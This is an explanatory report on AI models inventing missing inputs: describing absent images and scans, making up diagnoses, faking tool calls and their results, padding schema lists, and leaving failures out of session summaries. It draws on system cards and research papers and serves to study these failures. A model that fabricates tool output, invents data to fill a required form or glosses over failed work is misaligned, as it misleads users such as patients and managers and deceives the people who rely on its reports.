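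Prompt wording is a more likely explanation for the differences in rates. Adding one instruction raised most models' rates above 90% on Phantom-0, and OpenAI later found that GPT-5.2 was more likely to invent answers about missing images under strict format requirements. Prompts that seem equivalent to a person can evidently produce very different rates.

The published results don't show how much each difference contributes. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same version of the model both sets of questions, with the same instructions and grader. Until then, neither 9% nor 60% should be quoted as GPT-5's rate of inventing images. The 9% covers only the reasoning version on questions about charts, and the 60% is an average across the models in the Phantom-0 test.

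### Invented scans and invented disease

A diagnosis based on a scan that never arrived could frighten a patient or lead to unnecessary treatment. To see what diagnoses a model gives in this situation, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of medical image: chest X-rays, brain MRIs, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), pathology slides and photographs of moles. They sent each prompt 200 times with no image attached and tallied the answers.

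"Normal" was among the most common results, as was the category for responses with no diagnosis, which included those that noticed the missing image. But diseases taken together outnumbered both. Several of the frequent diagnoses, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack, call for urgent action.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that models lean towards alarming interpretations when they are uncertain. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it covers one model and every prompt stated that there was one attachment, a statement they had already found to raise the rate of invention. The request for a "final diagnosis" may also lead the model to name a disease. People rarely ask for a diagnosis of a mole they aren't worried about, so the model's training text probably contains many more such requests followed by bad news than by good news. To measure the skew, the researchers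 would need to compare the invented diagnoses with the model's diagnoses of a representative set of real images.

The skew toward abnormal findings is not universal. In Phantom-0, where the prompts did not mention an attachment, GPT-5 was asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray and wrote a complete radiology report that found nothing wrong. This could be more dangerous than an invented tumour, because a patient with an alarming result will probably get a second test, while one with a clear result may go home.

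A Carnegie Mellon University study found a lower rate, with models inventing a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 responses. That rate measures a narrower failure than Phantom-0's 60%, which also counts responses that describe an absent scan without naming a disease.

### Missing tools and missing context

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 text prompts that test how a model handles missing inputs. The first set asks the model to run code, read a file, execute a shell command or query a database, although no tool for this is connected. The model passes if it tells the user that it has no such tool, and fails if it makes up the output and leads the user to believe that a tool ran. The second set is the missing-context test described earlier, with its absent attachments and unfilled template slots.

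Anthropic found that earlier Claude models often invented an exchange with a tool they didn't have. They wrote a properly formatted tool call, followed by a made-up result, such as output from a shell or a database. Mythos Preview consistently said it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

#### A mislabelled chart

The card's text says that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings. But in the chart beneath it, captioned "Hallucination rate", Mythos Preview has the tallest bars, which would mean it had the highest rate. A reader pointed out this contradiction and suspected a labelling error.

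The reader was almost certainly right that the bars in the Mythos Preview card show non-hallucination rates. When Anthropic ran the same two sets on Claude Opus 4.8, it captioned the chart "Non-hallucination rate" and treated higher bars as better in the text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, also interprets the bars this way, and gives the values as 84.8% for missing tools and 93.8% for missing context. Anthropic later reported 89.5% and 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

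A reader who trusts the label will mistake success rates for failure rates. Press coverage of Opus 4.7 made this mistake, reporting that leading models invent inputs about 90% of the time, when the true figures are close to 10%. The table converts the scores to failure rates, so lower is better. The last two rows cover all the prompts, and the others cover only the better-documented test.

| Model | Invented a tool's output | Invented missing context |
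|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.9% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% | 8.2% |

#### How the choice of prompts affects the rates

Anthropic made the test hard by selecting prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. This guarantees a bad score for Opus 4.6 and makes the improvement since then look larger than it is. Prompts that cause one model to hallucinate are also likely to affect others, especially close relatives such as Opus 4.5, which could be why the small Haiku 4.5 did better than either Opus model. All the models should fail less often in ordinary use, even when a tool really is missing.

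Anthropic picked the missing-tool prompts because Opus 4.6 had failed them, but the model still passed 26% of them. It apparently invents a result on one attempt at a prompt and not on another, so a user who gets one honest answer has learned little about the next attempt.

Comparisons among the later models are fairer, because Anthropic did not select the prompts based on those models' mistakes, but the differences are small. With 500 prompts, the two-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on missing context could easily be chance, and their gap of nearly five points on missing tools is borderline. Opus 4.8 did best of all on missing tools. On missing context, it scored lower than Mythos Preview and slightly lower than Opus 4.7, though the difference from Opus 4.7 is within the margin of error.

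Opus 4.8 had a mediocre result on missing context even though it is unusually cautious about facts. When Anthropic compared six models on four tests of factual recall, Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on each, mainly because it abstained more. The contrast suggests that knowing when a fact is uncertain and noticing that an attachment is missing are at least partly separate skills.

#### Figures for newer models

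Published figures are harder to compare for models after Opus 4.8. The honesty section of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 covers factual recall, honesty under pressure and carelessness in investigations, but not the two sets of 500 prompts. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, which could refer to invented inputs, invented facts or both.

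Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Mythos 5.1 hallucinates inputs significantly less than previous models. The claim comes from an automated audit, in which one model investigates another across many simulated situations and the results are scored for many kinds of behaviour. In the audit of Opus 5, Anthropic averaged such scores over about 3,200 investigations per model.

Such an audit can show that one model is better than another, but not how often a model fails when an input is missing, because most of the situations may have nothing missing. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scores behaviours even in sessions where they are unlikely to arise.

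OpenAI's rates for missing charts and broken tools date from August 2025 and describe models that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra have since replaced. Results improved from o3 to gpt-5-thinking and from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, so further improvement is plausible, but this doesn't justify assuming a particular rate for the models of autumn 2026.

### Inputs that arrive but go unread

A model can also invent content for a document it did receive, if it reads only part of the document and guesses the rest. Tests that remove the entire input can't detect this.

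AbsenceBench, which Harvey Fu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models can identify what has been deleted from a text when they are given both the original and the shortened copy. The texts are poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false reports of deletions. The texts were only about 5,000 tokens long on average, and models of that generation were very good at the reverse task of finding a sentence inserted into a long document.

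These models therefore had trouble detecting omissions even when they were given the original to compare against and explicitly told to look for what was missing. A user who forgets to include page twelve of a report provides neither the original nor that instruction. AbsenceBench shows that a model may not detect the missing page, but it doesn't show that the model will invent the page's contents.

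One audit planted 144 contaminated items in its material. When a model had to check the material in large batches, it found 4 of them, about 3%, and also reported items that did not exist. A person who saw only the model's list might have thought the search was careful, because the list would not have shown that nearly all the planted items were missing.

Anthropic observed a similar kind of guessing in programming. When asked what a piece of code does, Claude often relied on reasonable assumptions about the names in it instead of tracing the code. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic tested this with small programs in which those assumptions are wrong. In one, a function silently caps a value that another function passes to it, and the model can find the right answer only by following the value through several files. Opus 4.7 got 25% of the problems wrong, while Opus 4.8 made no mistakes.

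In a related test, Anthropic gave models the record of a programming session that had partly failed, for example with tests that did not pass, and asked them to summarize the work. Mythos Preview left out the important failures in 27.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. Such omissions can mislead a user about the record as much as inventions can. Mythos Preview did poorly on this test even though it had done very well at noticing missing attachments.

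Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations. They use short inputs, but Anthropic expects the failures to be most common in long ones, so a perfect score on a small program is limited evidence of how a model will do on a large one.

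## Why does a model invent a missing input instead of reporting it?

The most likely reason is that training text contains many examples of people discussing inputs they have and very few of people pointing out that one is missing. When someone writes "please see the attached report", the reply usually discusses the report and only occasionally says "you forgot the attachment". Similarly, an article that says "the chart below shows" goes on to describe the chart. If the software that collected the page kept only the words, the model learns from a description of a chart it never received. So when a model responds to a request about a missing attachment by describing its content, it follows a very common pattern in its training text.

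*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of this argument for images, in two propositions about models that take both images and text. The argument could apply equally to documents and tool results.

### Why training may not force a model to look

Each training example in this set-up has an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A, drawn from a distribution D. Given an image v and a question q, a model with adjustable numbers θ gives each possible answer a the probability p_θ(a | q, v). Training lowers the loss L(θ), the average of −log p_θ(A | Q, V) over D. The loss is small when the model gives correct answers a high probability.

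H(A | Q) stands for how uncertain the answer remains once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) for how uncertain it remains once the image is known too. The difference is the information that the image adds:

β(D) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Ahmed and colleagues call β "text-sufficiency". The name is confusing, because a small β means that the text nearly suffices.

Proposition 1 compares the best possible model, θ*, with θ_text, the best model whose answers never change with the image. It states that

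L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = β(D)

A model that uses both inputs minimizes its loss by giving each answer its true probability given the question and the image, which leaves a loss of H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the image does best with the true probability given the question alone, which leaves H(A | Q). The difference between these losses is β. This proof assumes that the models can represent these probabilities exactly, and the result concerns the average loss over all of D, not over a finite training set.

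Suppose every question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the image always shows the answer, and the answer is yes 90% of the time. A model that reads every image perfectly has a loss of 0, and one that ignores the images and gives "yes" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.33. If the model's probability always matches the share of yes answers, the loss from ignoring the images is only 0.06 when 99% of the answers are yes, and 0.69 when yes and no are equally common. So when one answer is very common, the loss barely distinguishes a model that uses the images from one that ignores them.

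Whether real data has a small β depends on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial models questions from ten domains without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Supplying the images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain. The paper points out that these figures are not estimates of β, but they suggest that the premise of a small β holds in some domains and fails badly in others.

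Proposition 1 shows that the loss allows a model to ignore images, but not that training produces such a model. For that, Ahmed and colleagues argue that developers usually build an image model on top of a pretrained language model, so the text side predicts many answers well from the start and leaves little error for the visual side to learn from. Asadi and colleagues had suggested something similar, that models take the shortest route to the correct answer.

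Neither argument explains why Gemini 3 Pro invented a Texas number plate. The characters on a plate can't be worked out from a question about it, so a model that ignored images would do very badly on such questions in training. Proposition 2 offers a reason why a model that reads real photographs well can still invent the contents of a missing one.

### Filling in the missing image

Proposition 2 assumes that every training image is present and belongs to its question. The loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model does when the image is missing (v = ∅) or belongs to another question. Two models could give identical answers on every training example and have the same loss, even if one declines when the image is missing and the other reports a number plate.

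This much follows directly from the assumption. But the model still has to produce some reply to a missing image, and here Ahmed and colleagues make a supposition about how it does so:

p_θ(a | q, ∅) = ∫ p_θ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability of each image given the question, as learned from the training data, and v* is the most likely image. In the middle expression, the model averages its answers over all the images that would plausibly come with the question. In the last expression, it answers as if it had received the single most likely image, which is a good approximation only if one kind of image dominates. Statisticians call this way of filling in missing data imputation, though the paper does not prove that models do it.

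If they do, the average seems closer to the truth than the single most likely image. Gemini 3 Pro gave Asadi and colleagues a range of diagnoses for the same missing scan. When they asked what language a missing newspaper was written in, it answered Spanish and quoted two mastheads. On a lower reasoning setting, it answered Chinese and quoted some of the characters.

The average also explains how inventions can be accurate. If p̂ matches how often each image actually accompanies the question, the integral equals p(a | q), the true probability of each answer given the question alone, which is how θ_text answers. Answering about an imagined typical image is then as accurate as the best possible guess from the text.

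Ahmed and colleagues use the formula to explain why invented scans tend to show disease. People collect and publish medical images because the images show something noteworthy, so p̂ is skewed towards images with abnormal findings. Suppose 60% of the mole photographs in a model's training data showed melanoma. A model that averaged over likely images would report melanoma in about 60% of its replies, and one that always filled in the most likely image would report it every time. Both would greatly overstate the risk to a typical user, since most moles are harmless.

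This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure p̂ for any model. GPT-5's report of a normal chest X-ray could also fit the account, because collections of chest X-rays may well include many normal ones. To predict which answer a model will favor, researchers would need to count what the training images for each type of question show.

### What happens when the training changes

Ahmed and colleagues tested part of the argument by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, only on questions paired with their proper images. Before and after this training, they asked it questions with a blank or wrong image and measured how often it answered as if it had the right one. The rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, and reached 100% on blank images. The model's accuracy on real images also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%.

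A language model judged these replies, and human checks showed that it counted too many as inventions. But the same model judged both versions, so the overcount is unlikely to explain a doubling.

When the training also included blank images, with a refusal as the correct reply, the model stopped inventing answers about blank images. But it still answered 91.6% of questions that came with a wrong image. This fits Proposition 2, since training determined the model's behavior only for the kinds of input it included.

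The proposition alone doesn't account for the jump to 96.4%. The extra training removed nearly all of the original model's refusals, even though a loss that never tests missing images could have left its behaviour on them unchanged. The habit of always answering evidently spread to inputs outside the training set. A grader that gives no credit for declining would probably strengthen the same habit.

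Other evidence also suggests that training choices matter more than model size. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with plain black ones and counted how often open models invented an answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented answers to 45.8% of questions, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of about the same size, did so for 4.7%. Increasing model size within a generation had no consistent effect. The rate fell slightly, to 40.4%, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but rose from 45.8% to 76.4% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in post-training explain the improvement in Qwen3-VL, though they can't separate the effect of these changes from that of other differences between generations.

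They also accidentally raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of invention from 45.8% to 99.7% by training it to prefer the answers it gave with the real image over those it gave with the black one. They think the model memorised the preferred text without learning to use the image. A simpler explanation may be that they trained it not to refuse. They later discovered that their rule for selecting training examples mistook many refusals for inventions, so many of the replies they trained the model to avoid were probably refusals.

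OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when something was missing, so the assumption that training never includes missing inputs is also out of date for some commercial models.

### Assuming an image and being told to guess

If inventing an image were just a way of guessing from the text, a model should do equally well when openly told to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared the two using GPT-5.1 and three sets of multiple-choice questions. In mirage-mode, they removed the images but left the prompt unchanged, so it still referred to an image. In guess-mode, they added "However, the image has been removed for this question" to the instructions and told the model to take its best guess based on its knowledge and give its reason.

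| Benchmark | Accuracy with images | Accuracy in mirage-mode |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% |

Random choice among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so the model did about twice as well as chance without seeing anything. Its accuracy fell in guess-mode on all three benchmarks, and the paper describes the decline as significant in most categories. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better in mirage-mode in 23 subjects, better in guess-mode in five, and equally well in two. If it were equally accurate in both modes and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

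The model and the questions were the same in both conditions, so the added instruction very probably caused the drop. A benchmark's designers therefore can't tell a model to guess and expect to find every question that is answerable without its image, because the model may get more of them right when it isn't told the image is missing.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has at least two ways of operating. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question's text, but when it assumes there is an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and the experiment allows more ordinary explanations. The added instruction revealed that the image was missing, asked for a guess, and asked for a reason. The word "guess" may have led the model to reason less. The model may also sometimes have declined to choose an option, which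 would count as a wrong answer.

Memory could also explain the drop in accuracy. The prompts in both conditions named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raises Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, perhaps because the model saw the same or similar questions in training. An extra sentence about a missing image makes the prompt look less like those questions and could make recall harder. To test this, researchers could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, or tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to imagine a typical one. If accuracy recovered in the second case, it would be much more convincing that the model has a separate way of answering. The comparison also covers only one model and one wording.

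Ahmed and colleagues' formula is consistent with the result but doesn't predict it. If filling in a typical image already gives the best answer the text allows, an instruction to guess can't improve that answer and may make it worse, but the formula doesn't explain why it would make it worse.

### Does anything inside the model register the absence?

A model might invent an input because its internal activations don't encode that the input is missing. Alternatively, the activations might encode this without it affecting the reply. Researchers have to examine the activations to tell which explanation is correct.

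The best-known work of this kind is about factual questions. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in the internal numbers of small open models that indicate whether the model recognises a name in the prompt, such as a film or a city. Pushing the numbers towards "unknown" made the model decline questions about things it knew, and pushing them towards "known" made it invent facts about things it didn't. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a tendency to decline is active by default and signals for a familiar name suppress it. The model says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer for "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity signals, the model made up an answer for Batkin.

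Both teams altered the signal and saw the answers change, which is good evidence that the signal helps control whether a model declines. But both studied known and unknown entities, not missing inputs, and a model can recognise the name TechCorp whether or not TechCorp's report is in the prompt. If a familiar name suppresses the tendency to decline, models might invent missing reports more often for famous companies than for obscure ones. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by sending the same request, with no file attached, about companies of both kinds.

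Hong and Quan's experiment with black images is closer to the case of a missing input. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell whether the model had received the real image or a black one. For each of nine models, the best probe was right at least 99% of the time. The same models invented answers to anywhere from 1.1% to 99.4% of the questions about black images, so failing to register that the image was black can't explain the invented answers.

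The probe's success is less impressive than it sounds, because a black rectangle looks nothing like a photograph. In eight of the nine models, the probe was almost perfect from the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process its input. Hong and Quan claim only that the model's internal numbers contain this difference. Their probes don't show that the model uses it when generating its answer.

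They therefore also measured whether the black image affected the model's output. They checked whether it made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable, and whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. Out of 9,000 combinations of model and question, the results were:

- In 47.8%, the black image had both effects and the model declined to answer or said that the image was black.
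- In 28.1%, the black image had both effects, but the model invented an answer anyway.
- In 18.6%, it made statements about a black image more probable but barely affected the answer.
- In 5.6%, it did not make such statements noticeably more probable.

An earlier version of the paper gave the 28.1% figure as 75.9%, because of the rule that mistook refusals for inventions. Human reviewers looked at 25 replies in that group, and 20 of those replies gave no hint that anything was wrong with the image. A user who reads such a reply can't tell that the black image had made an admission more likely.

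An image that belongs to another question is harder to detect than a black one. Ahmed and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to separate proper images from a mixture of blank and wrong ones. Given one proper image and one from the mixture, the best probe ranked them correctly about 83% of the time. So the model's activations still contain some information about whether the image is wrong.

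*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when a model describes an image it wasn't given, it sometimes forms an internal representation much like the one a real image would produce, and sometimes answers from the text without representing any image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues reworded questions about the same image until one wording gave a "mirage-like" reply, meaning one that was nearly the same with and without the image, and another did not. They then trained probes on two open models to tell the replies apart. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose text contains few clues, probes that used the difference between the two replies' internal numbers were right 96% to 97% of the time. On MedXpertQA, where the text contains more clues, they were right 71% to 76% of the time. The researchers think this contrast suggests that inventing an image leaves a clear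 internal trace, while answering from the text does not.

The researchers call this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. A model that reports a fracture both with and without the X-ray may have read the real X-ray correctly, but the method would still count its reply as mirage-like. The researchers also took their internal measurements only while the model had the image. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the measurements without an image and check whether the results resemble those from a real image of the same kind.

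## What happens when the required format leaves no room to say that something is missing?

If a prompt asks about a missing chart and adds "Only output an integer", the model can't report that the chart is missing without breaking the format. It has to invent a number to follow the format. A reader would take even a zero as a value from the chart.

### Missing charts and strict output requirements

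OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this conflict in GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI again removed the images from CharXiv chart questions and measured how often the model tried to answer. This time it separated prompts with strict output requirements, such as the integer rule, from those with lenient ones.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
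| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI concluded that strict requirements had "partly driven" the increase, because GPT-5.2 put following instructions ahead of abstaining. The rate rose by about 55 percentage points under strict requirements and by 20 points under lenient ones. If the two sets of prompts are otherwise alike, strict formats explain a little under two thirds of the larger increase. OpenAI does not identify what else made GPT-5.2 more willing to answer even when it had room to say that the chart was missing.

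GPT-5.1 declined to answer about two thirds of the time whatever the format, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent missing information. The nearly identical rates also make it less likely that the strict prompts contained more tempting questions.

Results on the card's other measures were mixed. Deceptive replies in real traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, and the rate with broken browsing tools stayed at about 9%, but the rate on impossible programming tasks rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. Some of those tasks didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to try to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model was attempting the request in good faith and not falsely claiming success.

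OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, instead reports deception on prompts representative of ordinary use, so it doesn't show whether the conflict has eased. In health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI lists among GPT-5.4's weaknesses when information may be missing.

### One question in three formats

Software that uses a model's output usually needs it in a fixed form. This is often JSON, a text format for labelled data, with a schema that lists the fields and what each may contain. One field might accept only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", while another accepts any text. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that a new GPT-4o model using the Structured Outputs feature matched complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4.

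Output that matches the required schema perfectly can still contain false data. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, "which can result in hallucinations" if the input is unrelated to the schema. The service also requires every field to be present, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow the value null, which marks it as blank.

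Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how much the form matters. He showed thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. Nobody could know from the post alone. He wrote forty such posts, on subjects from health claims to parenting, and asked for the answer in three formats:

- **Free prose.** The model writes two to four sentences and can simply say that it has no replies to read.
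- **A form with an option.** Fixed-choice fields accept "insufficient evidence", and the other fields accept null.
- **A form with required fields.** The model must choose a sentiment from a fixed set, list a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote. No field has a value for missing evidence.

A program scored the forms by checking for concrete values. A language model judged the prose, and Usman checked that model against two others. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

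| Model | Free prose | Form with an option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of forty prose replies, never when the JSON form had an option to say that something was missing, and every time when the form had required fields and no such option. Both forms were JSON, so JSON alone can't be the cause. GPT-5.5 could also have refused in a sentence instead of filling in the form, because the schema was only part of the prompt in these runs.

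Haiku refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, although it had invented a reaction in more than half of its replies in the other two formats. So removing the option to say that something was missing made GPT-5.5 much worse and Haiku much better. Perhaps the lack of that option made the problem more obvious to Haiku, but Usman did not test this.

The format made little difference to Sonnet, which invented reactions nearly every time. Opus refused the required form in 39 of 53 trials.

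Usman emphasises that ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in 100% of their replies when the fields were required. Nine of those ten are open models that had already invented one in at least 65% of their prose replies, so they had little room to get worse. Only GPT-5.5 provides strong evidence that required fields can make an otherwise honest model invent an answer.

He also argues that training, not size, determines whether a model resists, since Haiku and Opus mostly refused while Sonnet complied. This is plausible, but comparing three models from one company can't isolate the effect of training from their other differences.

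### Fixed choices and text fields

Usman repeated the test with twenty customer support tickets. Each included details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had only the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or in the form with an option to say that something was missing. With required fields, it invented something on every ticket.

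The individual fields show what it invented:

| Required field | Tickets with an invented value |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment, from a fixed set | 20 of 20 |
| List of main complaints | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote, as free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the quote field. Like the five bullets that each mention a missing report, this answer follows the format and is honest. A fixed-choice field doesn't allow such an answer, so the model had to pick a mood. It chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts.

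The abstract's claim that the model "quotes customers it never heard" is therefore wrong for the tickets. The 100% rate depends on the sentiment field, because one concrete value is enough to count a ticket as invented. "Frustrated" is a reasonable guess from the ticket's history, so it is a milder failure than a false quotation. But a manager who sees it on a dashboard will probably assume that someone listened to the call.

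Usman argues that lists with a minimum length, like fixed-choice fields, leave no room for a disclaimer. But GPT-5.5 avoided inventing complaints on 17 of the 20 tickets, so the evidence against fixed-choice fields is much stronger than the evidence against minimum-length lists.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused to answer in the required format every time. Sonnet had described the mood of an unseen crowd in 90% of trials, but it never invented a customer quotation. Usman suggests that safety training may treat false quotations as more harmful than false summaries. He adds that asking for a word-for-word quote makes the invention especially obvious. Whichever explanation is right, a model's behaviour with one format is a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

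When the tickets included transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models completed every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution about filling in forms.

#### An instruction not to guess

Usman tested a system-message rule that told models not to infer sentiment and to state when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this rule cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With the required form, it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three open models. Another open model, Phi-4, went from inventing every time to never inventing, but only by leaving every field null, which violated the required format.

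Each model had only ten trials with this rule, enough to detect a complete reversal like Phi-4's but not a modest improvement. The result is still a warning for companies where one team writes the instructions and another designs the forms.

### When software enforces the form

The software that runs a model can also enforce a schema. At each step it blocks every token that would violate the schema, so the model must choose from the remaining tokens and cannot refuse in prose.

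Usman ran five open models this way. When the models had no way to report missing evidence, they invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials, which the set-up made almost inevitable. The runs that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null are more informative. Across these 200 trials (203 in the paper's text), the models never used either answer for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, though they chose "insufficient evidence" 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

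The models were able to produce the honest value in these runs, so its absence from the other fields was not a technical fault. Usman infers that the models chose not to forgo an answer, but their failure to use the option is not enough to show a strategy. Enforcing the format also changed little, since the same five models had invented reactions in at least 98% of trials when they were free to refuse.

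In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) ran a separate test of enforcement in English and Korean. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools for a request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee compared free replies with an enforced choice among the ten tool names and "None".

When no suitable tool existed, enforcing the format reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and never increased it. When a suitable tool existed, enforcement helped the models name it. So enforcing a format can make a model less likely to abstain even when the format includes a way to abstain.

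The word restriction was only one cause. Enforcement also limited replies to one line, and Lee tested that limit separately. In Korean, the one-line limit lowered the smallest model's abstention accuracy by 20 points. Adding the word restriction recovered 19.5 points, mainly by making unreadable replies readable. Requiring a very short answer can evidently reduce abstention accuracy by itself, at least in models this small.

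### How reliable are the PhantomFill results?

A single independent researcher produced *PhantomFill*, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the same items. Most results come from 40 trials per model and format, and the ticket results come from 20. A model that invented the missing information in all 40 trials could still have a true invention rate as low as 91%. This uncertainty hardly affects GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, but small differences, such as Opus's 9% and 13%, could be due to chance.

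Usman generated the posts and tickets from templates to be sure the answers were absent. These texts are probably less varied than real documents, and they don't show how often real forms require information that the input lacks.

He also reached the commercial models through different command-line tools, Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the Claude models. Both tools may add instructions he couldn't see. He argues that these would only weaken the effect, but a tool made for programmers might equally include an instruction to follow output formats exactly. Comparisons between GPT-5.5 and Claude are therefore uncertain. Comparing GPT-5.5's three results with each other is safer, because all three came from the same tool.

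### Real documents with too few items

In the closest follow-up, *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open models 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job adverts, and asked for every item of a certain kind, such as every request in an email. The schema required a minimum number of items, which was sometimes more than the document contained. They registered their plan before the main run.

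The table shows how often the models listed more items than the document contained. In the middle column, the required minimum was three or five items. In the last column, the required minimum was one item, and the document had none.

| Condition | Too few items | No items |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 82.4% |
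| Minimum enforced, "N/A" permitted | 51.0% | 30.0% |

Stating a minimum did not lengthen the lists when a document already had enough items, and stating a maximum barely changed how often models listed too many. This is good evidence that the extra entries were caused by a minimum the document could not meet, rather than by the form in general.

Permitting "N/A" helped a great deal here, although the open models in *PhantomFill* had ignored a similar option. One reason may be that Barali and Paudel also told the models in the prompt to use "N/A" when information was unavailable. Model size may matter too. Their two smallest models hardly used "N/A" and still padded more than 80% of their lists, and most of Usman's open models were small. The largest of his nine used the option most.

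Most of the extra entries were real text from the document. One email contained a single request, but the minimum was three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a remark about the accounting group and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". It misreported the email by presenting the last two as requests. When the prompt showed a minimum, checking that each entry occurs in the source would miss nearly half of the extra entries.

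Reasoning before answering raised the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists with too many items from about 45% to over 80%, even though the reasoning mentioned the shortage in nearly nine out of ten of the padded cases.

Barali and Paudel argue that following the schema doesn't justify returning three entries when the document contains fewer requests. A developer writes the schema once, before seeing any documents, while the instruction to list the requests concerns the document at hand. If the schema's minimum took priority, any filler would count as correct, including "Thanks, Alan". Their argument seems right, since a developer who asks for at least three requests presumably wants requests.

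A few schemas require list entries that the input may not contain. In a collection of 9,542 public schemas, Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% require at least one entry in some list of text or records, which an empty document can't supply. Only 0.3% require two or more.

Models sometimes fill in fields even when they could leave them blank. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a task that needed only three of a web tool's twenty fields. Models filled in 5.4 on average, including some whose values they couldn't have known, and one model put an asterisk in every field. When the researchers hid the irrelevant fields, the average fell to exactly three.

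### The cost of refusing

If a model honestly refuses in a paragraph when a program expects a form, the program will usually report an error. That can stop the data pipeline, the chain of programs that passes the model's output along. Usman calls this the refusal tax. In his test with social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with the "insufficient evidence" option avoided both inventing information and breaking the form.

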